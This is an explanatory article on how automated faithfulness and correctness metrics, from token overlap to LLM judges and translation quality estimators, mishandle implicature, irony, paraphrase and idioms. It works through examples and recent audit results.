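# Why automated faithfulness and correctness metrics misjudge non-literal and implied meaning

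## What these metrics measure and what implied meaning is

Automated evaluation metrics are programs that score the text a language model produces. Developers rely on them because comparing two systems can take thousands of judgements, and human readers are slow and expensive. Most of these metrics check either whether the output matches a known right answer or whether a source document supports it. Both are fairly easy to check when people state their full meaning, but they often imply part of it. For example, suppose one friend asks another, "Are you coming tonight?", and she replies, "I'm too tired." Almost any reader would accept "She declined" as a summary, although she never said no and her words literally described only how she felt.

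In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) built a dataset partly from exchanges like this, including one that is nearly identical. Diane asks whether Sophie would like to go to a party, and Sophie answers that she is too tired. The dataset pairs the exchange with four statements. "Sophie claims to be too tired" is explicit, while "Sophie would prefer not to attend the party this evening" is only implied. A third statement, that Sophie is excited to attend, contradicts the exchange, and a fourth, that the party will take place outside, is unrelated to it. A good metric would accept the first two statements and reject the others. The hard part is distinguishing the implied statement from the unrelated one, since the exchange states neither.

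### Faithfulness and correctness

Faithfulness is whether the source supports what the output states. Correctness is whether the output gives the right answer, usually measured by comparing the output with a known answer. If the tired friend changes her mind and turns up at ten, "She declined" is still a faithful summary of the conversation, but "no" is an incorrect answer to "Did she go?"

Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, make a similar distinction. They count an output that departs from its source as unfaithful even if it is true. Their test requires the source to guarantee the output. If the source is "it is cold and wet", the output "it is cold" passes, but "it is cold and windy" fails because nothing in the source establishes that it is windy. They designed the test for paraphrases and translations,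 where this strictness makes sense. Applied to the party example, it would also fail "She declined", since tired people do sometimes go out.

Usage in the field is looser than this. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) uses "faithfulness" for both agreement with a source and agreement with a known answer, so a published faithfulness score may measure either one.

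### The families of metric

The oldest metrics count the words an output shares with a text that a human has approved. ROUGE and BLEU compare the word sequences in the two texts, and exact match requires the texts to be identical. Any metric that compares an output with an approved text or answer is reference-based. If the approved summary is "The friend said no", the output "She declined" scores zero because the two share no words. Malin and colleagues note that word-overlap scores remain popular even though they ignore synonyms and give connectives the same weight as content words.

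Learned scores replace counting with a neural network. BERTScore converts the words of both texts into lists of numbers that reflect how people use them, then measures how close the lists are. Two sentences on the same subject can be close by this measure while stating different facts. COMET, a common metric in machine translation, learns from human ratings to predict the score a person would give. Some learned scores do quality estimation (QE), which means scoring a translation against its source, without a reference translation.

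An entailment classifier takes a source and a statement and classifies whether the source guarantees the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Claim checking splits an output into separate claims and tests each one against evidence, often with an entailment classifier. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. Malin and colleagues find that, across summarisation, question answering and translation, LLM judges are most often the metric closest to human judgement.

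### Ways of meaning more than the words

Paraphrase is the mildest gap between wording and meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) defines paraphrases as texts of any length that share a meaning but may differ in words and structure. It gives an example with no words in common, "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do." Texts with nearly identical wording can also have opposite meanings, as when removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. There is no settled standard for how close two texts must be to count as paraphrases, and some of the definitions collected in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) require only approximately the same meaning.

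An idiom is a phrase whose meaning does not come from its separate words. "He kicked the bucket" is a paraphrase of "He died" when read as an idiom, but is unrelated to it when read literally. A list of idioms would solve that case but would not help with irony, where a speaker uses words in their ordinary sense to convey roughly the opposite. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, a truck driver caught in a blizzard tells his dispatcher, "The weather's lovely."

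Entailment, presupposition and implicature are relations between a text and some further statement. Under the usual definition, given in Coppock's *Implication Relations* (2012), A entails B if B is true whenever A is. "Mary invited Fred and Jack" entails "Mary invited Fred." A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Mary stopped smoking" presupposes that she used to smoke, and "Mary didn't stop smoking" normally does too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) treats this survival under negation as standard evidence of a presupposition. An ordinary entailment doesn't survive negation in this way, so "Mary didn't invite Fred and Jack" leaves open whether she invited Fred.

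An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. Hearers infer it, and the speaker can cancel it. For example, a woman who is asked whether she is coming and replies "I'm too tired" implicates that she isn't. Havaldar and colleagues use a broader term, implied entailment, for any statement that follows from a text only with something more, such as world knowledge or pragmatic reasoning. Many implied entailments are not entailments in Coppock's sense.

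### Grice's maxims and cancellation

The philosopher H. P. Grice, who coined the term "implicature", also proposed an explanation of how hearers get from "too tired" to "not coming". He argued that people in conversation generally contribute what its shared purpose requires. This is the cooperative principle, and it has four maxims. The maxim of quality is to be truthful and have grounds for what one conveys. The maxim of quantity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sets out, is to give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxim of manner is to be clear, which includes being brief and orderly.

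The friend would then reason as follows. She said she is tired, which by itself doesn't answer the question. She doesn't seem to be ignoring the question, so her tiredness must bear on whether she is coming. Tired people tend to stay at home, and she and the friend each know that the other knows this. She has done nothing to block the conclusion, so she means that she isn't coming. Hearers reason this way instantly and mostly without noticing.

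Speakers can also convey meaning by openly breaking a maxim. According to the summary in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025), the listener notices the violation, still assumes that the speaker is cooperating, and infers a meaning on that basis. The truck driver breaks the maxim of Quality. Grice's own example for Quantity is a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. By saying so little, the referee implies that the candidate is weak.

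Since the conclusion depends on these assumptions as well as on the meaning of the words, a speaker can withdraw it without contradiction, as in "I'm too tired, but I'll come for an hour." Coppock contrasts this with saying that Jane ate oatmeal for breakfast but didn't eat breakfast, which is contradictory because the first half entails what the second half denies. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the friend had asked "How are you feeling?", the original reply would have conveyed nothing about the evening. Occasionally an implicature is also an entailment (a mathematician might say that Tom is 67 to convey that his age is a prime number), but typically it is not. "She declined" is therefore right for the exchange as it stands, but one more clause could make it wrong, so a metric that accepts only what the source guarantees has to reject it.

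Grice's theory is better at explaining implicatures after the fact than at predicting them. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all do, supposedly because a cooperative speaker would have said "all" if it were true. By the same reasoning, the sentence should also convey that "several athletes smoke" is false, since the speaker could have said that instead, but hardly anyone hears it that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the derivation seems plausible only because we already know which conclusion is right. Speakers also don't always cooperate. A defendant asked whether he was in the bank might answer that he took his mother to the hospital that day, hoping the jury will wrongly conclude that he wasn't in the bank.

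The theory gives no procedure for producing a full list of a text's implications that a metric could check against. Evaluation has to rely on what competent readers take from the text, and they do not always agree.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection occurs when a metric marks down an output that competent readers accept, such as failing "She declined" because tired people sometimes go to parties. A false acceptance occurs when a metric passes an output whose conveyed meaning is wrong. For example, a summary of the blizzard call might read "The driver says the weather is lovely." The key words match the source, and a claim checker will find a sentence that supports it, but a dispatcher who reads only the summary will wrongly expect the truck on time.

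In the party example, reducing one error can increase the other. A metric loose enough to accept "She declined" may also accept "She is ill", which is a guess. This trade-off doesn't apply to irony. Making the metric stricter about wording will never catch the error in the weather summary, because the summary is faithful to the wording.

### Testing a metric against human raters

Researchers find out how often a metric errs by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. Their findings depend a good deal on the method of comparison.

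Correlation measures whether the metric's scores rise and fall with the human ones. If raters give three summaries 3, 4 and 5 points and the metric gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, even though none of the scores match. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with humans is 0.95, but its agreement with them, corrected for chance, is only 0.45. Of the 54 real LLM judges tested in the paper, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, and 27 of those also agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or better.

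For yes-or-no verdicts the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human ones. It misleads when most outputs are good. Say raters accept 90 of 100 summaries and reject 10. A judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate and useless. Balanced accuracy averages two shares, that of the good outputs the judge accepts and that of the bad outputs it rejects, so false rejections and false acceptances weigh equally however rare the bad outputs are. Cohen's kappa instead takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

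κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here is the useless judge beside one that makes more mistakes overall but can tell good from bad:

| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 summaries | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Accepts 72 of the 90 good, rejects 8 of the 10 bad | 80% | 80% | 0.35 |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by balanced accuracy when the aim is to compare models. To see why, suppose one system writes good summaries 90% of the time and another 80%. The discerning judge in the table would pass 74% of the first system's summaries and 68% of the second's, which understates the gap but ranks the systems correctly. The judge that accepts everything would pass 100% of both systems' summaries, so its results wouldn't show which system is better.

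That arithmetic assumes that the judge errs equally often on both systems, which is doubtful when meaning is implied. If the better system writes more idiomatically, and the judge therefore accepts only 70% of its good summaries, that system's score drops to 65%, below the worse system's score.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can be lower than the raw agreement rate. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, an LLM judge agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of 200 grading decisions. Kappa was only 0.69, because chance alone would have given about 66% agreement. Kappa between two human reviewers was 0.82. The judge's main error was accepting wrong answers, a bias that *BLUEX v2* considers preferable for ranking models but that would be a poor fit for catching misleading summaries.

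In pairwise ranking, raters and the metric each see two outputs and pick the better one instead of assigning scores. If they pick the same output in 8 of 10 pairs, agreement is 80%. The agreement rate depends heavily on how ties are treated. *MindTailor* (2026), which evaluates emotional-support replies, takes its standard of comparison from earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, in which humans agreed with each other about 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer and 81% when the researchers left ties out.

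These measures capture implied meaning only if the test items contain it. If 5 outputs in 100 depend on irony for their meaning, a metric that gets all five wrong and everything else right still agrees with the raters 95% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement of 83% between LLM judges and experts across 13 studies. Han and colleagues drew their items from reading comprehension, technical support and corporate documents, among other sources. High agreement on such material is good evidence that a judge can grade factual answers, but weak evidence of how it would handle the truck driver example.

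## Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Suppose a reading test asks how Sam, a character in a story, responded to an invitation. The reference answer is "He declined the invitation." One model correctly answers, "He said he was too tired to come." Another incorrectly answers, "He accepted the invitation." The older metrics either fail to distinguish these two answers or score the wrong one higher.

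### Exact match and token F1

Before testing for an exact match, evaluation code usually converts the answer and the reference to lower case and removes punctuation and articles, so the reference becomes "he declined invitation". An identical answer would score 1, but neither of these answers is identical, so both score 0.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. (A token is a unit of text, here a word.) Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 combines the two so that a low value of either pulls the score down:

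F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sam's right answer has eight words and shares only "he" with the three-word reference. The second "he" doesn't count as a match, because the reference contains the word only once. Precision is therefore 1/8, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.18. The wrong answer has three words after "the" is removed, and it shares "he" and "invitation" with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. The word "accepted" reverses the meaning, but it lowers the score no more than any other mismatched word would.

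Evaluators who need a verdict often pick a threshold score, such as 0.5, and accept every answer that reaches it. A threshold doesn't help in this example, because any threshold low enough to accept the right answer also accepts the wrong one.

Even plain paraphrase causes the same problem. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, discuss a passage on the history of Silesia and the question of which other state ruled it. "The early Polish state" and "Poland" mean the same thing there, but their F1 is 0 because "Polish" and "Poland" are different tokens. Wrong answers can also score well. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, reports that word overlap misses the match between "championship game" and "title game" but gives credit to an answer with the wrong year. An answer can also contain all the right words in the wrong relation,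 a problem that *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) raises for marking science answers. For example, "The Earth orbits the Moon" has an F1 of 1.0 against "The Moon orbits the Earth".

The traditional fix is to list several reference answers and keep the best score. This works when the alternatives are few and predictable, as with "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", but nobody can list in advance all the ways Sam might excuse himself.

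How often this matters depends on the questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two models answer factual questions from three standard datasets and asked human annotators to label the answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. Such errors also affect training when developers use these checkers as rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

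### BLEU and embedding similarity

Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation. For each sequence length n, it finds pₙ, the share of the output's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

N is normally 4. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − r/c) if the output is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. Without this penalty, a system could score well by producing a single word that is likely to be in the reference.

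With N set to 2 and the articles left in, "He accepted the invitation" matches three of its four words and one of its three word pairs ("the invitation"), so its BLEU score is √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.5. The right answer shares no word pair with the reference and scores 0. With the usual N of 4, both answers score 0 because neither shares a three-word sequence with the reference. Such zeros are common in short texts, which is one reason BLEU suits whole test sets better than single answers. In translation, BLEU's dependence on wording also lowers the scores of free translations of idioms.

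Embedding similarity tries to get past wording altogether, by comparing the lists of numbers (embeddings) that a neural network produces for the two texts. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the lists, treated as arrows u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |u| is the length of the arrow u. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. BERTScore applies this measure to individual words. It pairs each word of the answer with the most similar word of the reference and averages those similarities to get precision. For recall, it pairs each word of the reference with the most similar word of the answer and averages again. It then combines precision and recall as F1 does.

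Comparing embeddings helps with "Polish" and "Poland", whose embeddings are close. But "accepted" and "declined" tend to be close too, since people use both about invitations, offers and applications. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) compares metrics on short summaries of hotel descriptions. The cosine similarity of LaBSE embeddings had a correlation of only 0.12 with human judgements of error. Similarity stayed high even when a summary contained an unsupported detail, because the summary and the description were about the same hotel.

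### LLM answer matching

In LLM answer matching, a language model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer means the same as the reference, given the question. Including the question helps the model judge implied meaning. For example, "He said he was too tired to come" counts as a refusal because somebody had invited Sam, a fact that token F1 and BLEU do not use.

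Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, separated comparing an answer with a reference from the harder task of judging it without one. They used competition mathematics, where a rule-based program can establish which answers are right, and measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, a chance-corrected statistic much like kappa. DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the reference, because it didn't need to be able to solve the problem itself.

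The same pattern held for questions with answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues hand-graded 800 model responses to questions from the academic benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They found that recent small matchers agreed with a human nearly as well as two humans agreed with each other. Strong judges without the reference did worse, and in over 80% of their errors they accepted a wrong answer. The comparison favoured matching, though, because it kept only questions that both annotators considered specific enough to have a single correct answer, which removed more than half of the material.

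Answer-equivalence models older than the current LLMs are now mainly of historical interest. The best known is BEM, a small classifier from 2022 trained to decide whether two answers are equivalent. It appears below as a baseline.

### Recent audits

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek model to label open answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, as equivalent to the reference answer or not. One of the researchers reviewed 127 of the answers, set aside three as too ambiguous to label, and agreed with the model on 120 of the other 124 (96.8%). If the three ambiguous answers all counted as errors, agreement would be 94.5%. The model also correctly labelled 195 of 200 specially constructed answers, half of them equivalent to the reference and half not. Leaving out ambiguous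 answers is reasonable when the aim is to check exam labels, but answers that depend on implication are more likely than most to be left out.

In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) re-scored extractive question answering, in which the reference is normally a phrase copied from a passage. They took 50 questions from each of four datasets, dropped 39 whose reference was wrong, and collected 1,288 answers to the remaining 161 from eight models. A human marked each answer as correct or incorrect. On average, exact match correlated with these marks at 0.22 and token F1 at 0.40, compared with 0.85 for the best LLM judge. Changing the F1 threshold made little difference, and the best setting they tried reached only 0.45.

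The choice of metric also changed which models scored well. On DROP, a dataset that requires numerical reasoning, Gemma 2 9B scored 40% under exact match, while the much larger Qwen 2 72B scored only 14%. When the LLM judge reviewed the answers that exact match had rejected, the scores rose to 70% and 78%. Much of the exact-match score depended on formatting, such as whether a model wrote "93.5" or "93.5%".

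Both audits relied on one human per answer, whereas Han and colleagues had three annotators for every item in their test of 54 judges. Feng and colleagues had two annotators per answer and a third to settle disagreements. These annotators looked up the facts themselves and did not see the references. The table gives results for 384 answers to trivia and search questions. The first column of numbers is the average credit a grader withheld from correct answers, and the second is the average credit it gave to wrong ones.

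| Grader | Credit withheld from correct answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Token F1 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| BEM | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| LLM judge with references, yes or no | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| FactForm | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The LLM judge removes most of the false rejections without BEM's leniency. It still withholds a fifth of the credit that correct answers should receive, mostly because the list of references is incomplete. If the list omits a correct answer, a judge given only the list has little basis for accepting it. FactForm, the grader that Feng and colleagues propose, accepts any answer that matches a reference and otherwise consults a note compiled from Wikipedia. The program that compiles the note is given the question but not the answer, so it can't select evidence to suit the answer. FactForm more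 than halves the credit withheld from correct answers, but it gives wrong answers somewhat more credit than the yes-or-no judge does.

Other audits find mainly the opposite error, in which the automatic judge accepts a wrong answer. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crowded images, a human check of 1,800 graded responses disagreed with the automatic grade 64 times, and 61 of those were false acceptances. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which covers data analysis, found 22 false acceptances and 9 false rejections in 450 cases. The difference between audits probably comes as much from the standard the human checkers applied as from the automatic judges. The *LongDS-Bench* annotators compared each response with the official answer, so they had no reason to credit a correct answer that the official one left out. A high agreement rate doesn't show which way a matcher errs, so anyone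 who adopts one has to check this on their own material.

### What answer matching still gets wrong

Saparina and Lapata compared two matchers from the same model family, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 235 billion. Their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average, but where they disagreed, the small one was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious reformulations of the right answer. That difference is negligible for a benchmark of names and dates. But an indirect reply like Sam's is almost by definition a less obvious reformulation, so the gap could be considerably larger for such replies than the average suggests.

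Automated judges are also weak on answers that give too much or too little information. In the audit by Ho and colleagues, the best judge's correlation with humans was 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names but 0.35 for occupations, though the last figure rests on just nine questions. Asked what profession two men shared, a model answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer" where the reference was "actor". The judge accepted this and the human didn't. The judge also accepted "hip hop artist" for a man whom the reference described as a professional wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. A human might object because, under Grice's maxim of quantity, someone who names one occupation when asked about a man's profession normally implies that it is the whole answer. *A-TMA* (2026), which tests the long-term memory of AI agents, reports similar disagreements. Its judge and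 a human agreed on 93 of 100 outputs and disagreed mainly on relative time expressions and on answers that named the right thing but left out a necessary qualifier.

Whether two answers match sometimes depends on unwritten conventions, such as how far a number may be rounded. *AutoVerifier* (2026) treats these conventions as something a matcher can learn from its recurring mistakes.

A judge model may also rely on its prior knowledge instead of the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones, so a judge following its instructions would have to accept answers that contradicted its prior knowledge. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that plainly matched the new reference. Better prompts didn't fix this. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same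 test, so stronger models seem less prone to this error. It matters little for questions like Sam's, since a judge has no prior knowledge of an invented character.

No published audit appears to test answer matching specifically on indirect or implied answers. The closest is a check in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), a study of how models retrieve facts from very long texts. A human who couldn't see the LLM judge's scores regraded 60 responses, and the few disagreements were mostly on questions that required logical inference. But the model needed that inference to get from the text to its answer, which it then stated outright, so the judge didn't have to work out what the answer implied.

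That study's grading instructions allow paraphrases only if they do not "add, remove, or change information". A judge who applied this rule strictly would reject "He said he was too tired to come", because it adds a reason and doesn't say that Sam declined. The judge could therefore understand that Sam had refused and still mark the answer wrong.

Ho and colleagues found that their best judge agreed with humans more closely when it wasn't given the source passage (a correlation of 0.91, up from 0.85), presumably because comparing two short factual answers is simple and the passage only distracts. But the passage may determine whether an implied answer is correct. If the story goes on to say that Sam complained of tiredness and then agreed to come for an hour, the implicature is cancelled, and a judge that sees only the question and the two answers can't detect this.

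### When word overlap is enough

The study of hotel descriptions is the best recent evidence in favour of simple metrics. It uses "highlights", short promotional lines that a language model wrote from a hotel's description. For each of 120 highlights, Schmidtová and colleagues asked about 20 people whether it contained an error, then measured how closely each metric's scores followed the share who said yes. There is no reference highlight, so the metrics compare each highlight with the source description and the study tests faithfulness.

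Counting the words that the highlight and description had in common gave a correlation of 0.63, higher than BLEU (0.51), BERTScore (0.57) and AlignScore (0.58), a metric trained to detect unsupported statements. Only a recent entailment classifier did better, at 0.67, but with 120 items that difference is too small to mean much. Older entailment classifiers reached 0.18 at most. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that trained metrics learn to spot the mistakes of past models and don't transfer well to new models or subjects, a problem that word counting avoids because it involves no training.

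Word overlap works unusually well for hotel highlights, because a faithful highlight tends to reuse the description's own terms, such as "Mall of the Emirates", and an invented detail usually brings in words that the description lacks. To test their annotators' attention, the researchers used one highlight that praised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River, and almost any count of shared words would give it a low score.

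The result is weaker evidence about errors that reuse the source's words. In the 120 highlights, people looked only for unsupported and contradictory statements. The correlation of 0.63 doesn't cover a later round, in which people could also mark facts taken out of context as misleading and did so for 19% of 496 new highlights.

Word overlap also did not beat LLM judges in a direct comparison, because Schmidtová and colleagues tested three LLMs on the later highlights and gave them the harder task of marking the exact words in error. GPT-4o marked far too much and o3-mini far too little. But the human annotators were also unreliable (only a third passed both attention checks), so it is hard to say how badly the models did.

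Word overlap is therefore a reasonable choice when a correct output can be worded in only a few ways and errors usually introduce new words. Dates, figures and names often meet both conditions if the code handles differences in format, and so do summaries that stay close to their source. Word overlap also works better when the systems being compared phrase things similarly. Otherwise it partly ranks them by style, as exact match did on DROP. Sam's answers meet neither condition, because the right one shares almost no words with the reference and the wrong one changes only one word.

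An answer that exactly matches the reference can usually be accepted safely, even where overlap is too crude a measure for rejecting answers. In the table above, wrong answers received an average exact-match credit of 0.01. Ho and colleagues recommend sending only the answers that fail exact match to an LLM judge, and found that this gave nearly the same scores as having the judge grade everything.

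## Scoring translations of idioms, slang and metaphor

"He will finally pay you back when pigs fly" means that he never will. A word-for-word French translation ends with "quand les cochons voleront", which keeps the pigs but loses the idiom. A good translator would use the equivalent French idiom, "quand les poules auront des dents" ("when hens have teeth"). A reference translation would help a metric because it would probably mention hens too. But people who want a translation scored often have no reference, because if they had one, they wouldn't need the translation. A quality estimation (QE) metric therefore has only the English sentence to compare with the French candidate, and the better candidate mentions hens and teeth instead of flying pigs.

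### How COMET, MetricX and GEMBA produce a score

COMET and MetricX are families of neural networks that learn from human ratings of translations. Most of the ratings come from WMT, an annual conference that runs machine translation competitions. Some are direct assessments, in which a person gives each translation an overall score. Others follow the MQM scheme, in which a person marks each error and classifies it by type and severity. Developers start with a network that has already learned from text in many languages. They give it a source text and a translation, compare its output with the human rating, and adjust the network to bring the two closer. After many repetitions, the network can score translations that nobody has rated.

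COMET models output a quality score, so higher is better. MetricX outputs an error score from 0 to 25, so lower is better. Both families include models that use a reference as well as the source and models that don't need a reference. CometKiwi, a COMET model, only scores without a reference (QE), while MetricX-24-Hybrid can score with or without one.

This training doesn't treat idioms separately. The network learns whatever patterns the ratings contain, and in news reports and other plain prose, a translation that turns pigs into hens is nearly always wrong. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Mapping* that QE metrics perform poorly on non-literal text partly because the underlying networks learned mainly from literal or formal writing.

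GEMBA scores translations by prompting an LLM, so it needs no training on ratings. In GEMBA-DA (for "direct assessment"), the LLM is given the source and the translation and scores the translation from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100 ("perfect meaning and grammar"). In GEMBA-MQM, the LLM lists the errors by type and severity, and a formula converts the list into a score. Neither prompt mentions idioms, so the result depends on whether the LLM recognizes an idiom and judges the translation against its figurative meaning.

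### Literality bias and the preference ratio

Literality bias means scoring a literal translation above an idiomatic one that conveys the meaning better. In *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) tested 21 systems for it: eleven COMET and MetricX models, and ten LLMs with GEMBA-style prompts. They assembled 163 triplets, each of which pairs an English sentence containing an idiom with a literal translation and an idiomatic one. The triplets cover nine target languages, with 38 for Spanish, 20 for French and 15 each for Arabic, Chinese, Greek, Italian, Japanese, Russian and Turkish. The researchers then joined sentences at random into passages of two to five, which brought the total to 10,963 items.

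For each system and language they calculated a preference ratio:

preference ratio = average score of the literal translations / average score of the idiomatic translations

The ratio divides the average score for literal translations by the average for idiomatic ones, and a value above 1 indicates literality bias. If an LLM judge gives the literal French translations an average of 42 and the idiomatic ones an average of 90, the ratio is 42/90, or 0.47, so the judge favours the idiomatic versions. MetricX counts errors, so the researchers inverted the fraction for that metric. An average of 5 error points for literal translations and 2 for idiomatic ones gives 2/5, or 0.4.

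The table shows the lowest and highest ratios across the nine languages for a selection of the systems. (The LLMs had their reasoning mode on, and the last column belongs to a second test, described below.)

| System | Parameters | Preference ratio | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.6 billion | 1.07 to 1.45 | −0.80 to −0.07 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 10.5 billion | 0.68 to 1.13 | −0.20 to 0.71 |
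| MetricX-23-QE-XXL | 13 billion | 0.88 to 1.72 | −0.43 to 0.27 |
| MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL | 13 billion | 0.37 to 0.77 | 0.36 to 0.96 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 32 billion | 0.73 to 1.60 | −0.49 to 0.64 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 32 billion | 0.72 to 1.18 | −0.37 to 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.28 to 0.49 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

The 2022 CometKiwi model scored literal translations higher than idiomatic ones in every language. For Greek, the average score of the literal translations was 1.45 times that of the idiomatic ones. Of the 21 systems, only Gemma-4-31B and the two larger sizes of MetricX-24-Hybrid favoured the idiomatic translations in all nine languages.

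Model size clearly affects the bias toward literal translations. Within the MetricX-24 family, the smallest model was biased in seven of the nine languages and the largest in none. Marmonier and colleagues attribute this to larger models memorising more idioms, since nobody can work out from the words alone that hens with teeth mean "never". But size isn't sufficient. MetricX-23-QE-XXL has as many parameters as MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL but was biased in eight languages. The newer model was trained on more MQM data and on artificial examples of errors that are rare in the WMT ratings, such as fluent translations unrelated to their source. OLMo-3-32B, which is about as large as Gemma-4-31B but was trained on far less text in languages other than English, also favoured literal translations in seven languages.

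Letting the LLMs reason before answering did not reliably help, since reasoning is of little use to a model that hasn't learned the expression. With reasoning on, the smallest Gemma model's ratio for Greek rose from 2.12 to 3.24, meaning it scored literal translations more than three times as high as idiomatic ones.

MetricX's ratios can't be compared directly with those of the LLM judges, because MetricX scores are error points and the judges' scores are quality points. Suppose MetricX gives idiomatic translations 1 error point and literal ones 2. The ratio is 0.5, which looks like a strong preference. If the same metric reported quality as 25 minus the error points, the scores would be 24 and 23 and the ratio 0.96. The table therefore shows that both MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL and Gemma-4-31B prefer idiomatic translations, but not which has the stronger preference.

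### Ranking partly literal translations

The second test is better for that comparison, because it uses only the order of the scores. Marmonier and colleagues took passages of three sentences and made four translations of each, with none, one, two or all three of the sentences rendered literally. A good metric would score the passage lower the more literal sentences it contained. Kendall's tau measures how closely a metric keeps to that order. Four translations form six pairs, and if there are no ties:

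τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 6

A metric that gets five pairs right and one wrong has a tau of 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing averages 0, and a negative tau means the metric tends to score literal sentences higher.

MetricX-24-Hybrid-XXL scored only 0.36 for Arabic and 0.39 for French, or about four pairs in six. Gemma-4-31B scored above 0.9 in seven of the nine languages. Its lowest score was 0.72 in Greek, or about five pairs in six.

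The order the test treats as correct is a little rough, because a reader might well find one absurd sentence worse than two mild ones. In one Spanish passage, one version has two idioms translated word for word, "happy to see his back" and "call a spade a spade", while another has only "don't put all your eggs in one basket". Spanish has a similar saying about eggs and a basket, so that supposedly faulty sentence is close to something Spanish speakers would say.

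A formal check of the triplets might have caught such cases, but the researchers did not run one. They and their native-speaker colleagues compiled the sentences with the help of dictionaries and did not measure how far independent readers agreed with them. The study has no human ratings, so it can show which translation a metric scores higher but not whether the scores are about right. The large number of items is also somewhat misleading, because they recombine 163 sentences. Greek has 15 sentences, each of which appears in about a fifth of the three-sentence passages, so a few unfamiliar idioms could account for much of the poor results in that language.

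Two further limits probably make the metrics look better than they would be in general use. English was the only source language, and the researchers kept only idioms with a ready equivalent in the target language, leaving out those a translator would have to explain or recast. They also tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the proprietary LLMs that many people use as judges could do better or worse. Finally, they used a single prompt, so nobody knows how much of the bias would disappear if the prompt told the LLM to watch for idioms.

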